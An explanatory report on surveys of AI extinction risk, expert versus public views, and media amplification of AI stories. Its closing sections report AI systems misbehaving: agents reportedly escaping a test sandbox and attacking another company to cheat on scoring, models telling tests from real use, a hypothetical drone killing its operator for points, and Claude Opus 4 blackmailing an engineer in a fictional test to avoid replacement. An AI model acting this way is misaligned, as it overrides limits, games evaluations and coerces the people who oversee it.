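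| Group | Date of forecast | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
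| Expert panel, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The rows do not form a trend, and neither do the opinion polls of 2025 and 2026. The rows cover different questions. Answers should be higher when a question includes disempowerment than when it counts only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors, and higher when it has no deadline than when it ends in 2100.

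Definitions cause similar problems in shorter-term forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts on 24 risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' responses. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years.

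That is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. A disaster that kills millions ought to be far less likely than one that kills 50. Axios's phrase also covers AI gaining dangerous capabilities, which may account for some of the difference. The two studies also recruited different people, and the results of a Delphi study depend heavily on whom its organisers invite.

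Surveys from autumn 2026 show that worried AI researchers are easy to find, but not what share of the field is worried or whether researchers had become more alarmed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Two of that autumn's surveys were very small, with 103 researchers questioned by the website Cybernews and 50 by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Even perfectly random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 10 and 14 points, and researchers who reply to a journalist during a public alarm are unlikely to be a random sample.

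### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who put a probability on extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or model to base it on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, even though large impacts are very rare, because they understand how asteroids move. There are no past superintelligences to count, and no theory predicts what one would do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, averaging a thousand guesses produces a more stable number but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

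Some of the people who offer estimates also doubt how reliable they are. Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Grace says her respondents' forecasts are probably not reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates.

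She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. One is that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys disproved this. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't apply here, because this reason only requires the answers to be sincere. The other is that governments have to decide whether to restrict AI, and either choice is a bet on how large the danger is. Grace thinks it is better to use the guesses of many well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

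Some decisions may not need precise estimates, however. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about eight. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when the final survey asked them to divide $50 billion from scratch. The difference between a 0.4 percent risk and a 3 percent risk hardly affects whether more safety research is worthwhile. It matters much more for an expensive policy, such as an international halt to AI development, where the weakness of the estimates is a serious problem for people who rely on them.

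Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to reassuring numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, ranging from 99.9 percent by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01 percent by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. If nobody has the evidence to justify the first figure, nobody has the evidence for the second either, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody can find an objective probability but argues that subjective estimates still help in setting priorities.

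This reply could apply equally to any number of invented disasters that nobody can rule out, so there has to be some positive reason to single out AI. People who worry about AI point to arguments like those made in the tournament, and to companies that are openly trying to build systems more capable than people. These are reasons to investigate the risk, but they aren't enough to calculate its probability.

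Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that there must be some way to prove them wrong. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is hard to falsify. Human survival to 2036 would not disprove it, since the forecast already treats survival as the likelier outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to check it. The best available substitute is to test the same people's shorter-term predictions, as the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do.

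Poorly supported estimates can also gain authority through repetition. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among researchers. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. Someone who asks several chatbots could conclude that 10 percent is widely accepted, even though the people who supplied the figure don't agree on it.

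### What researchers know about the systems they build

Researchers could better estimate the danger if they could predict what AI systems will be able to do and explain why the systems behave as they do. Their record of predicting capabilities is mixed. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. A forecast that moves 18 years closer in just over two years was not very good to begin with, though revising it in response to new evidence is sensible.

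Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked different random groups of researchers two versions. In 2023, the group asked when AI could do every task gave 2047, and the group asked about the full automation of every occupation gave 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. If researchers had a clear picture of how AI would develop, the wording would probably not change their answers so much.

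Experts acknowledge that they are unsure about AI's future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts of AI's progress and effects, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. This suggests that experts are not divided into two confident camps, even if the people who appear in newspapers give that impression.

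Explaining individual systems is harder still. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about a fifth of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Researchers can measure what a model does on a test without knowing why, much as a doctor can see that a drug works without knowing how. Relying on such tests becomes risky when the model behaves differently outside them.

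The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. A good safety test result is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested.

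Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it, Smartmania reports. The incident shows that a leading developer can fail to foresee and contain what its own systems do, but it doesn't show that the agents could have stopped people from switching them off, which a permanent loss of control would require.

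People who can't explain a model's behaviour can't promise that a more capable one will be safe. But anyone who confidently describes how the more capable model would overpower humanity is also claiming to know things about it that its makers don't.

### Whether there is a consensus to outrun

Researchers agree more about what to study than about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more or much more research on AI safety. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 percent since the previous survey.

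Experts do not agree on the probability of extinction. In every AI Impacts survey since 2016, well before ChatGPT, the typical AI researcher has not dismissed the possibility. Someone who thinks the risk is real but fairly small is therefore no more alarmed than the typical researcher, although most superforecasters would call even 5 percent much too high. A person who thinks extinction is more likely than not puts the risk above the median estimate of every group in the table, including the AI safety leaders, though a minority of researchers would agree.

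## The public and experts on the same questions, and whether knowledge reduces fear

In September 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Politico's pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The surveys asked about different outcomes and measured risk differently, so the 12-point gap does not show that the public is more alarmed than the experts.

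The same two surveys can also produce the opposite result if "moderate" answers are left out. The 63 percent includes 26 percent who called the risk moderate. Counting only people who saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain gives 37 percent of the public, 14 points below the researchers' figure. Neither survey gives a reason to match a 10 percent chance with "moderate" rather than "significant", so which group appears more alarmed depends on how the person comparing them matches the answers.

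### What a matched question would look like

The researchers gave numbers, while the public chose words such as "moderate", which have no fixed numerical meaning. The researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, which should raise their answers. The two surveys were 21 months apart, so events in between could explain some of the difference.

A matched question would give the public and researchers the same outcome, deadline and response scale in the same month. It could ask, "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI will kill more than nine in ten people before 2100?" The pollster would offer "I don't know" as a separate answer, because people often write 50 percent to mean that they have no idea. Asking about another danger, such as nuclear war, would also help. If the public gave higher numbers than researchers for that too, the two groups might just be using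 the scale differently. The results should include the median and the share above several cut-offs, so that nobody can select a single cut-off to support the conclusion they want.

Identically worded questions can still mislead if people interpret them differently. According to the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its regular survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), described one result as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A forecaster who was sure that a quarter of her colleagues would pick it should have answered 25 percent, even if she thought rapid progress had no chance.

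Nobody seems to have asked large samples of both the public and AI researchers a fully matched question about extinction. Good paired surveys exist on other AI questions, and a few come close to this one.

### Pew's paired survey

The largest comparison of public and expert views is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weights their answers to match the population.

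To survey experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, found email addresses for those living in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work relates to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so this group is broader than the technical researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. It warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

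| Question | Experts | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a good effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
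| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI will harm elections | 61% | 50% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

The forecasts about productivity, jobs, elections and the country as a whole are for the next twenty years.

In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a good effect on the country. Among the public, 35 percent expected a bad effect, 33 percent expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 16 percent weren't sure. Among experts, 15 percent expected a bad effect. The public is more pessimistic than the experts, but a substantial part of the 39-point gap in positive expectations comes from people who are undecided or expect a mixture.

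The experts were more pessimistic than the public on some questions. More of them thought AI would harm elections, and they were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 versus 33 percent). They also expected more job losses among lawyers. The two groups had similar worries about harms already visible in 2024, such as false information and biased decisions.

The public and experts were even closer on regulation. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 percent of experts and 16 percent of adults weren't sure whether the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI. Among those with a view, about seven in ten in both groups thought too little regulation was the greater danger. More than half of each group had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or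 in companies to develop it responsibly.

The choice of experts affects these results. Overall, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the country, but 63 percent of male experts did, compared with 36 percent of female experts, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent. That is still much higher than in the general public, where 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women were as hopeful.

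Pew surveyed both the experts and the public before the American election of November 2024, and therefore before the events of 2026. Either group, or both, could have become more worried since then, but Pew's figures can't show by how much.

### Who expects AI to advance faster

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when an AI model would achieve an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

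The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. When the survey opened, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and all three groups expected this to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model from Anthropic that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast for December. The public expected it to take more than ten years to reach eight hours, which is only about two and a half times as long.

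The public also expected AI to matter less than experts did. The institute used a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The average expert expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, and the average member of the public 7.25. Over the previous nine months, the experts had raised their forecast by 0.20, the superforecasters by 0.39 and the public by 0.07.

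These long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but the public has done worse than specialists on shorter-range ones. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists both did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public on the resolved questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Only some of those questions were about AI. But even the superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress, so the people who expect it to be slower than they did are probably wrong.

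The public is more worried than experts about AI, even though it expects the technology to advance more slowly. These views are compatible, because someone can fear losing a job at a call centre, or having a child who talks only to a chatbot, without expecting anything like superintelligence. Current systems, or slightly better ones, would be enough to cause either.

The institute also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years, much as Pew had. It found that 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public expected a good effect. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public figure is far above Pew's 17 percent, probably more because of who took part than because the public mood changed. Most of the institute's public panel had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights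 the panel to resemble the population, but that can't make its members as uninterested in AI as many other people are.

Among the institute's groups, about two-thirds of both the experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did half of the superforecasters.

### Germany, and the closest thing to a matched question on extinction

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups on 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI will destroy humanity". Each participant saw 15 at random and rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The public sample was 1,100 people in Germany. The 119 experts were academics from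 several countries, mostly Germany, whom the researchers reached through their own contacts and published email addresses.

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is neutral.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Personal risk | +19 | +35 |
| Usefulness | +15 | −5 |
| Good or bad overall | −4 | −20 |

As in the United States, the experts expected more to happen than the public did, and saw more use and less risk in it. But even the experts' average rating of these futures was −4, too close to zero to count as good or bad.

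The two groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely than others (correlation 0.73), but extinction was among the exceptions. Experts rated most statements as more likely than the public did, but the public gave higher ratings to "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans".

This is the most direct evidence that the public is more worried than experts about extinction, but it isn't very strong. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts would have rated any one statement. They used a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which can't be converted into a probability. An expert who gives extinction a 5 percent chance in the long run would reasonably tick "will not happen" for the next ten years.

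Pew surveyed many more people, but its closest question concerns a vaguer outcome. Thirty-five percent of adults and 20 percent of experts thought it likely that AI would cause major harm to humans in the next twenty years. Almost half of the experts thought it unlikely, compared with 18 percent of adults. "Major harm" could mean extinction, but also a wave of fraud or suicides. The two surveys agree on the direction of the difference, so the public probably does rate extreme harm as more likely than a broad group of AI experts does, but neither survey gives a usable estimate of how much more likely.

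Brauner and colleagues also looked at how people weigh risks against benefits. A statement's usefulness had about three times as much influence as its risk on whether experts rated it good or bad, while for the public it had only twice as much influence as risk. The two groups would therefore still disagree somewhat about whether AI was worth having, even if better information led them to agree on how large the risks were.

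### Dread, and what people don't know

The knowledge-deficit model, in which fear comes from ignorance, seems to fit these surveys well, because experts know more about AI than the public and are less afraid of it.

Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge itself reduces fear. They chose to work on AI, many of them are paid to build or study it, and three-quarters of those in Pew's survey expected it to benefit them personally. People who disliked the technology would mostly have chosen other work. Experts who presumably have similar knowledge also disagree depending on where they work. Pew found that 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies.

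Superforecasters are also hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge reduces fear. Many of them know little about AI, but in 2026 they were more optimistic than the experts about its effects on the country, and in the 2022 tournament they gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did. Their calm about AI can't come from understanding it better than the experts do.

Psychologists have offered a different account of why experts and the public disagree about danger. Starting in the 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly or controllable they seemed. Most of these qualities fell into two groups, *dread* and *unknown*. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and think the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on unknown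 if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

Dread mattered most in the public's judgements of risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth.

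Human extinction caused by AI would score near the top on both factors. It would be as catastrophic as any event can be, the scenario assumes that nobody can control the machine, and the threat would come from a new technology whose workings are invisible. Slovic's account therefore predicts that people will fear it even if they accept that it is unlikely. Telling them that the chance is 5 percent rather than 20 would do little to reduce that fear, because it doesn't depend mainly on the probability.

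AI also differs from most of the hazards in Slovic's studies. People who learn more about nuclear power find out that scientists understand radiation rather well, while those who learn more about large AI models find out that even the developers can't fully explain why the models behave as they do. Learning about AI therefore gives people a better reason to call the hazard unknown, and education could increase that part of their fear.

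Brauner and colleagues' German survey used methods from this line of research and reproduced one of its usual findings. Members of the public who thought AI was riskier also tended to think it was less useful (a correlation of −0.64), though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. People may start with a general like or dislike of a thing and work out both judgements from that. The correlation was much weaker among experts (−0.30), perhaps because they know enough to judge risks and benefits separately. This difference is the best evidence in the survey that expertise itself changes how people think about AI, but judging risks and benefits more separately need not make anyone less afraid.

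### When knowledge divides people

The deficit model also assumes that people who learn more will come to agree. In 2012 Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested this in a study of how about 1,500 Americans saw the risks of climate change. They measured each person's scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked about their values. The most knowledgeable people were, if anything, slightly less concerned on average than the others, though they should have been the most concerned if ignorance were the reason some people weren't worried.

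The average combined two opposite trends. People with more knowledge were more worried about the climate if they favoured equality and collective action, but less worried if they favoured individual freedom and traditional authority. Kahan's explanation was that people use their reasoning skills to defend their own group's beliefs, and that more skilled people are better at it.

AI has not so far become a mark of party loyalty. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much, and later polls found only moderate differences between the parties over extinction. If the issue did become partisan, teaching everyone more about AI might drive Americans further apart.

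Pew found that male and female experts were 27 points apart on whether AI would be good for the country, while men and women in the public were only 10 points apart. This looks like Kahan's result, but it probably doesn't show that knowledge widens the gap between men and women. So few of the public were optimistic that there was little room for a large difference, and in both groups men were a little under twice as likely as women to be optimistic.

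### Measuring knowledge and attitudes in the same people

A better test of the deficit model is to compare what each person knows about AI with how that person feels about it. The results conflict. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT, had more education and took more interest in politics thought AI was riskier. They also cite a 2024 study by Novozhilova and others in which people who were more competent with technology and more familiar with AI trusted it more.

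These two findings could both be true, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day might trust it a great deal and still be very concerned about what AI will do to society.

Such attitudes can move in different directions after a single experience. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), a small workshop study, participants filled in questionnaires before and after helping to design a mental health tool using ChatGPT. Their average rating of their own ChatGPT skills rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.19 out of 5. Their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59, on a scale that includes whether they think AI is dangerous. But their trust in what chatbots told them fell from 3.33 to 2.92. This before-and-after comparison can't show that learning caused the changes, and people who had just spent time designing an AI tool may have felt kindly towards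 it for that reason alone.

A more basic problem is that much of this research relies on people's own ratings of how much they know. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that these ratings are often only weakly related, or unrelated, to test scores, including on AI. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) gave teachers 25 test questions and 15 statements about their own abilities, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and its subtitle reports a "misalignment" between the two measures.

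If a study finds that people who rate their own knowledge highly are less afraid of AI, it may have measured confidence rather than knowledge. Confident people might rate themselves highly and also worry less, whatever they know about AI. Studies that use self-ratings can't separate this from the effect the deficit model predicts, which is that knowledge itself reduces fear.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI published since 2011. They conclude that support and resistance depend not only on knowledge but also on people's values and their relationship with the institutions that use AI. For example, a patient may trust an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital. Nearly 60 percent of the works relied on surveys and about 12 percent on survey experiments, so most of this evidence can show correlations between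 attitudes but not their causes. The review also found almost no research on artificial general intelligence, the subject of most extinction warnings. A link between knowledge and fear of hiring software would be weak evidence about whether knowledge reduces fear of extinction.

Some researchers still assume that better knowledge would calm people. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that "doom" stories in the media may lead the public to overestimate both AI's abilities and the chance of very unlikely disasters, but she doesn't measure what the public believes. The claim about abilities doesn't fit the surveys well. The public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do, and McClain and colleagues found that only 19 percent of adults thought the AI of 2024 would drive people better than a human driver, compared with 51 percent of experts. Her case is stronger on independent thought. Forty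 percent of adults expected AI to develop it within twenty years, while about half of the experts considered this unlikely.

Morris's claim about unlikely disasters depends on extinction being very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. A reader whom the news persuaded that the risk is 5 percent would have an estimate no higher than the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Morris is just as critical of "hype", which she thinks makes people trust AI too much. If she is right about both, a good course on AI should make some people less worried and others more.

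An experiment could test whether knowledge reduces fear by giving a random half of a large group a course on how AI models work and where researchers disagree, then testing everyone's knowledge and asking them the matched question about extinction several months later. The course would have to include what researchers don't know, because a course that left this out might well reduce fear without showing that understanding does.

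### Which way the gap runs

Pew, the Forecasting Research Institute and the German survey all found that the public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers recruit people and which answer options they offer. The public also expects slower progress than experts do. On the evidence so far, experts' forecasts have been more accurate, but they have still underestimated the pace.

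The public is probably more worried about extinction than the typical AI expert is, but the evidence for this is about 25 academics' ratings of one statement and a Pew question about a broader topic. In 2024, the two groups hardly differed on regulation.

If the public adopted the average expert's views, people would worry less about their jobs and perhaps about extinction. They would expect more from AI in medicine and expect powerful systems sooner, but they would still think the government was likely to do too little about those systems.

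## Three AI stories that were reported as more than they were

Most people learn what an AI system has done from the news, not from the researchers who tested it, and the story can change a good deal on the way. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares the spread of news about a danger to a signal travelling through a series of transmitters. It calls the people and organisations that pass the news on "amplification stations", including scientists, public agencies, campaigners, journalists and groups of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message, weakens or drops others, and sometimes adds new ones before passing it on.

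Researchers studying risk wanted to explain why events that do little physical harm can cause an enormous reaction. They thought the radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and increased opposition to nuclear power. They argued that people respond to what an event seems to signal. A train crash can kill many people without much wider effect because most people feel they understand trains, while a small mishap in an unfamiliar system suggests to them that nobody is in control and that worse will follow.

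AI is an unfamiliar system to nearly everyone. Three well-known stories about it left enough of a trail to show where the facts changed.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes chatbots trained at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own secret values for the items and got points for what it ended up with, or nothing if there was no deal. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then one of them practised against a partner, and the training software made it more likely to use words that had led to good deals.

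The credit for each word was roughly 0.95<sup>T−t</sup> × (r − μ), where r is the bot's score, μ the average score so far, T the length of the conversation and t the word's position in it. Words near the end of a high-scoring conversation got the most credit, but the formula did not reward correct English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of a bot repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. If that worked, training would strengthen the habit. When both bots were learning at once, each could adapt to the other's odd usage, and they drifted into lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me".

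The researchers had two ways of preventing this. They let only one bot learn and kept its partner as it was after training on human conversations. After every four updates to improve the learning bot's score, they made one to pull it back towards human language. According to Facebook's blog post about the research, most people who bargained with the finished bots didn't realise they were talking to a machine.

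The paper mentions only briefly that letting both bots learn "led to divergence from human language". Facebook itself was the first to make the finding sound more exciting, adding in its 14 June post that the bots "developed their own language for negotiating".

A month later the design magazine Co.Design ran a headline asking whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. The article explained that the AI had no reward for using English, but it also included the sentence "Then they stopped it," which Slashdot repeated in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. Readers could take "it" to mean the strange language, the experiment or the AI. The next day Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential risk, and later that month he and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about that risk.

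The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the bots' conversation from Co.Design and likened the case to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the following day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. A reporter at the end of this chain could have written the article without opening the paper. One headline that Quartz collected was "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Sun asked, "Are machines taking over?", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017).

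Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, two days after Inquisitr's article. The lead researcher, Mike Lewis, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been "no panic" and that the project was still running. He also said that his team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, so the phrase "shut down" had some basis. Even a BBC article debunking the story, republished by Citi 97.3 FM as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017), used it. The alarming versions got the motive wrong. Facebook stopped the experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people, which these couldn't do.

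An accurate explanation had been public for six weeks before the worst headlines appeared, but the false claim kept spreading. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found new posts repeating it four years later, with hundreds of interactions. The correction clearly missed some people, though a few hundred interactions can't show how its total audience compared with the original story's.

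### The drone that attacked its operator, 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. As Vice reported from the society's account, he described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. "We were training it in simulation," he said. When the operator refused permission, the drone lost the chance to score, so "it killed the operator". In his account, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

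The society put this in its online summary of the conference, under the heading "Is Skynet here already?" (Fear of Landing, *Be Nice to Your Drone*, 2023). The original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) preserved on his blog, described "one simulated test". A screenshot of the summary spread on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, and news sites picked it up.

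According to Vice's notes on its article, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" at 8:37 p.m. on 1 June and made clear that no real person had died. Shortly before 1 a.m., they added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m., they added a statement from the society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. That was less than eleven hours after the first of these changes, and nine or ten days after the conference.

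Journalists don't deserve most of the blame for this story. A senior officer had apparently said that his service trained the drone, and the conference's host had published his words. Kasperson and colleagues observed that a prestigious source can make up for weak information, at least for a while, and few sources on military AI looked better than the man in charge of testing it. Still, Vice had asked Hamilton's unit for comment and published without an answer, when waiting a day would have changed the story completely.

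The Daily Beast reported Hamilton's correction as "backtracking", which a suspicious reader could take to mean that the Air Force was hiding something. PolitiFact later checked Instagram posts that repeated the original version. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many people saw the claim and how many saw the correction.

When he withdrew the story, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, similarly wrote that his denial did not rule out a drone behaving this way. But a thought experiment is weak support for the claim that this outcome is plausible. It can show that a scoring rule would reward attacking the operator, but finding out whether a drone trained under that rule would discover this requires a test.

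### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report of about 120 pages on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, Claude was asked to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

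According to the system card, as quoted by Willison, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. eWEEK's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* adds that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail more often than earlier models.

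The testers had built the scenario to draw out this kind of behaviour. In it, Claude faced a threat, had a secret it could use against the person behind the threat, and was instructed "to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals". *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), an unsigned online summary of Anthropic's later investigation, explains that Claude could avoid being shut down only by taking an unauthorised action. The same summary gives a rate of "up to 96%", perhaps from another version of the test. Both figures measure how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a contrived situation, not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

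Headlines tended to omit that the scenario was fictional. The Decoder's headline was that Claude "blackmailed an engineer", although the article mentioned simulated threats. PC Gamer's headline for *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84 percent figure but not the scenario it came from. By contrast, Fortune (2025) used the words "fictional test" in the summary at the top of its article, and Quartz explained that Claude was working for an invented company.

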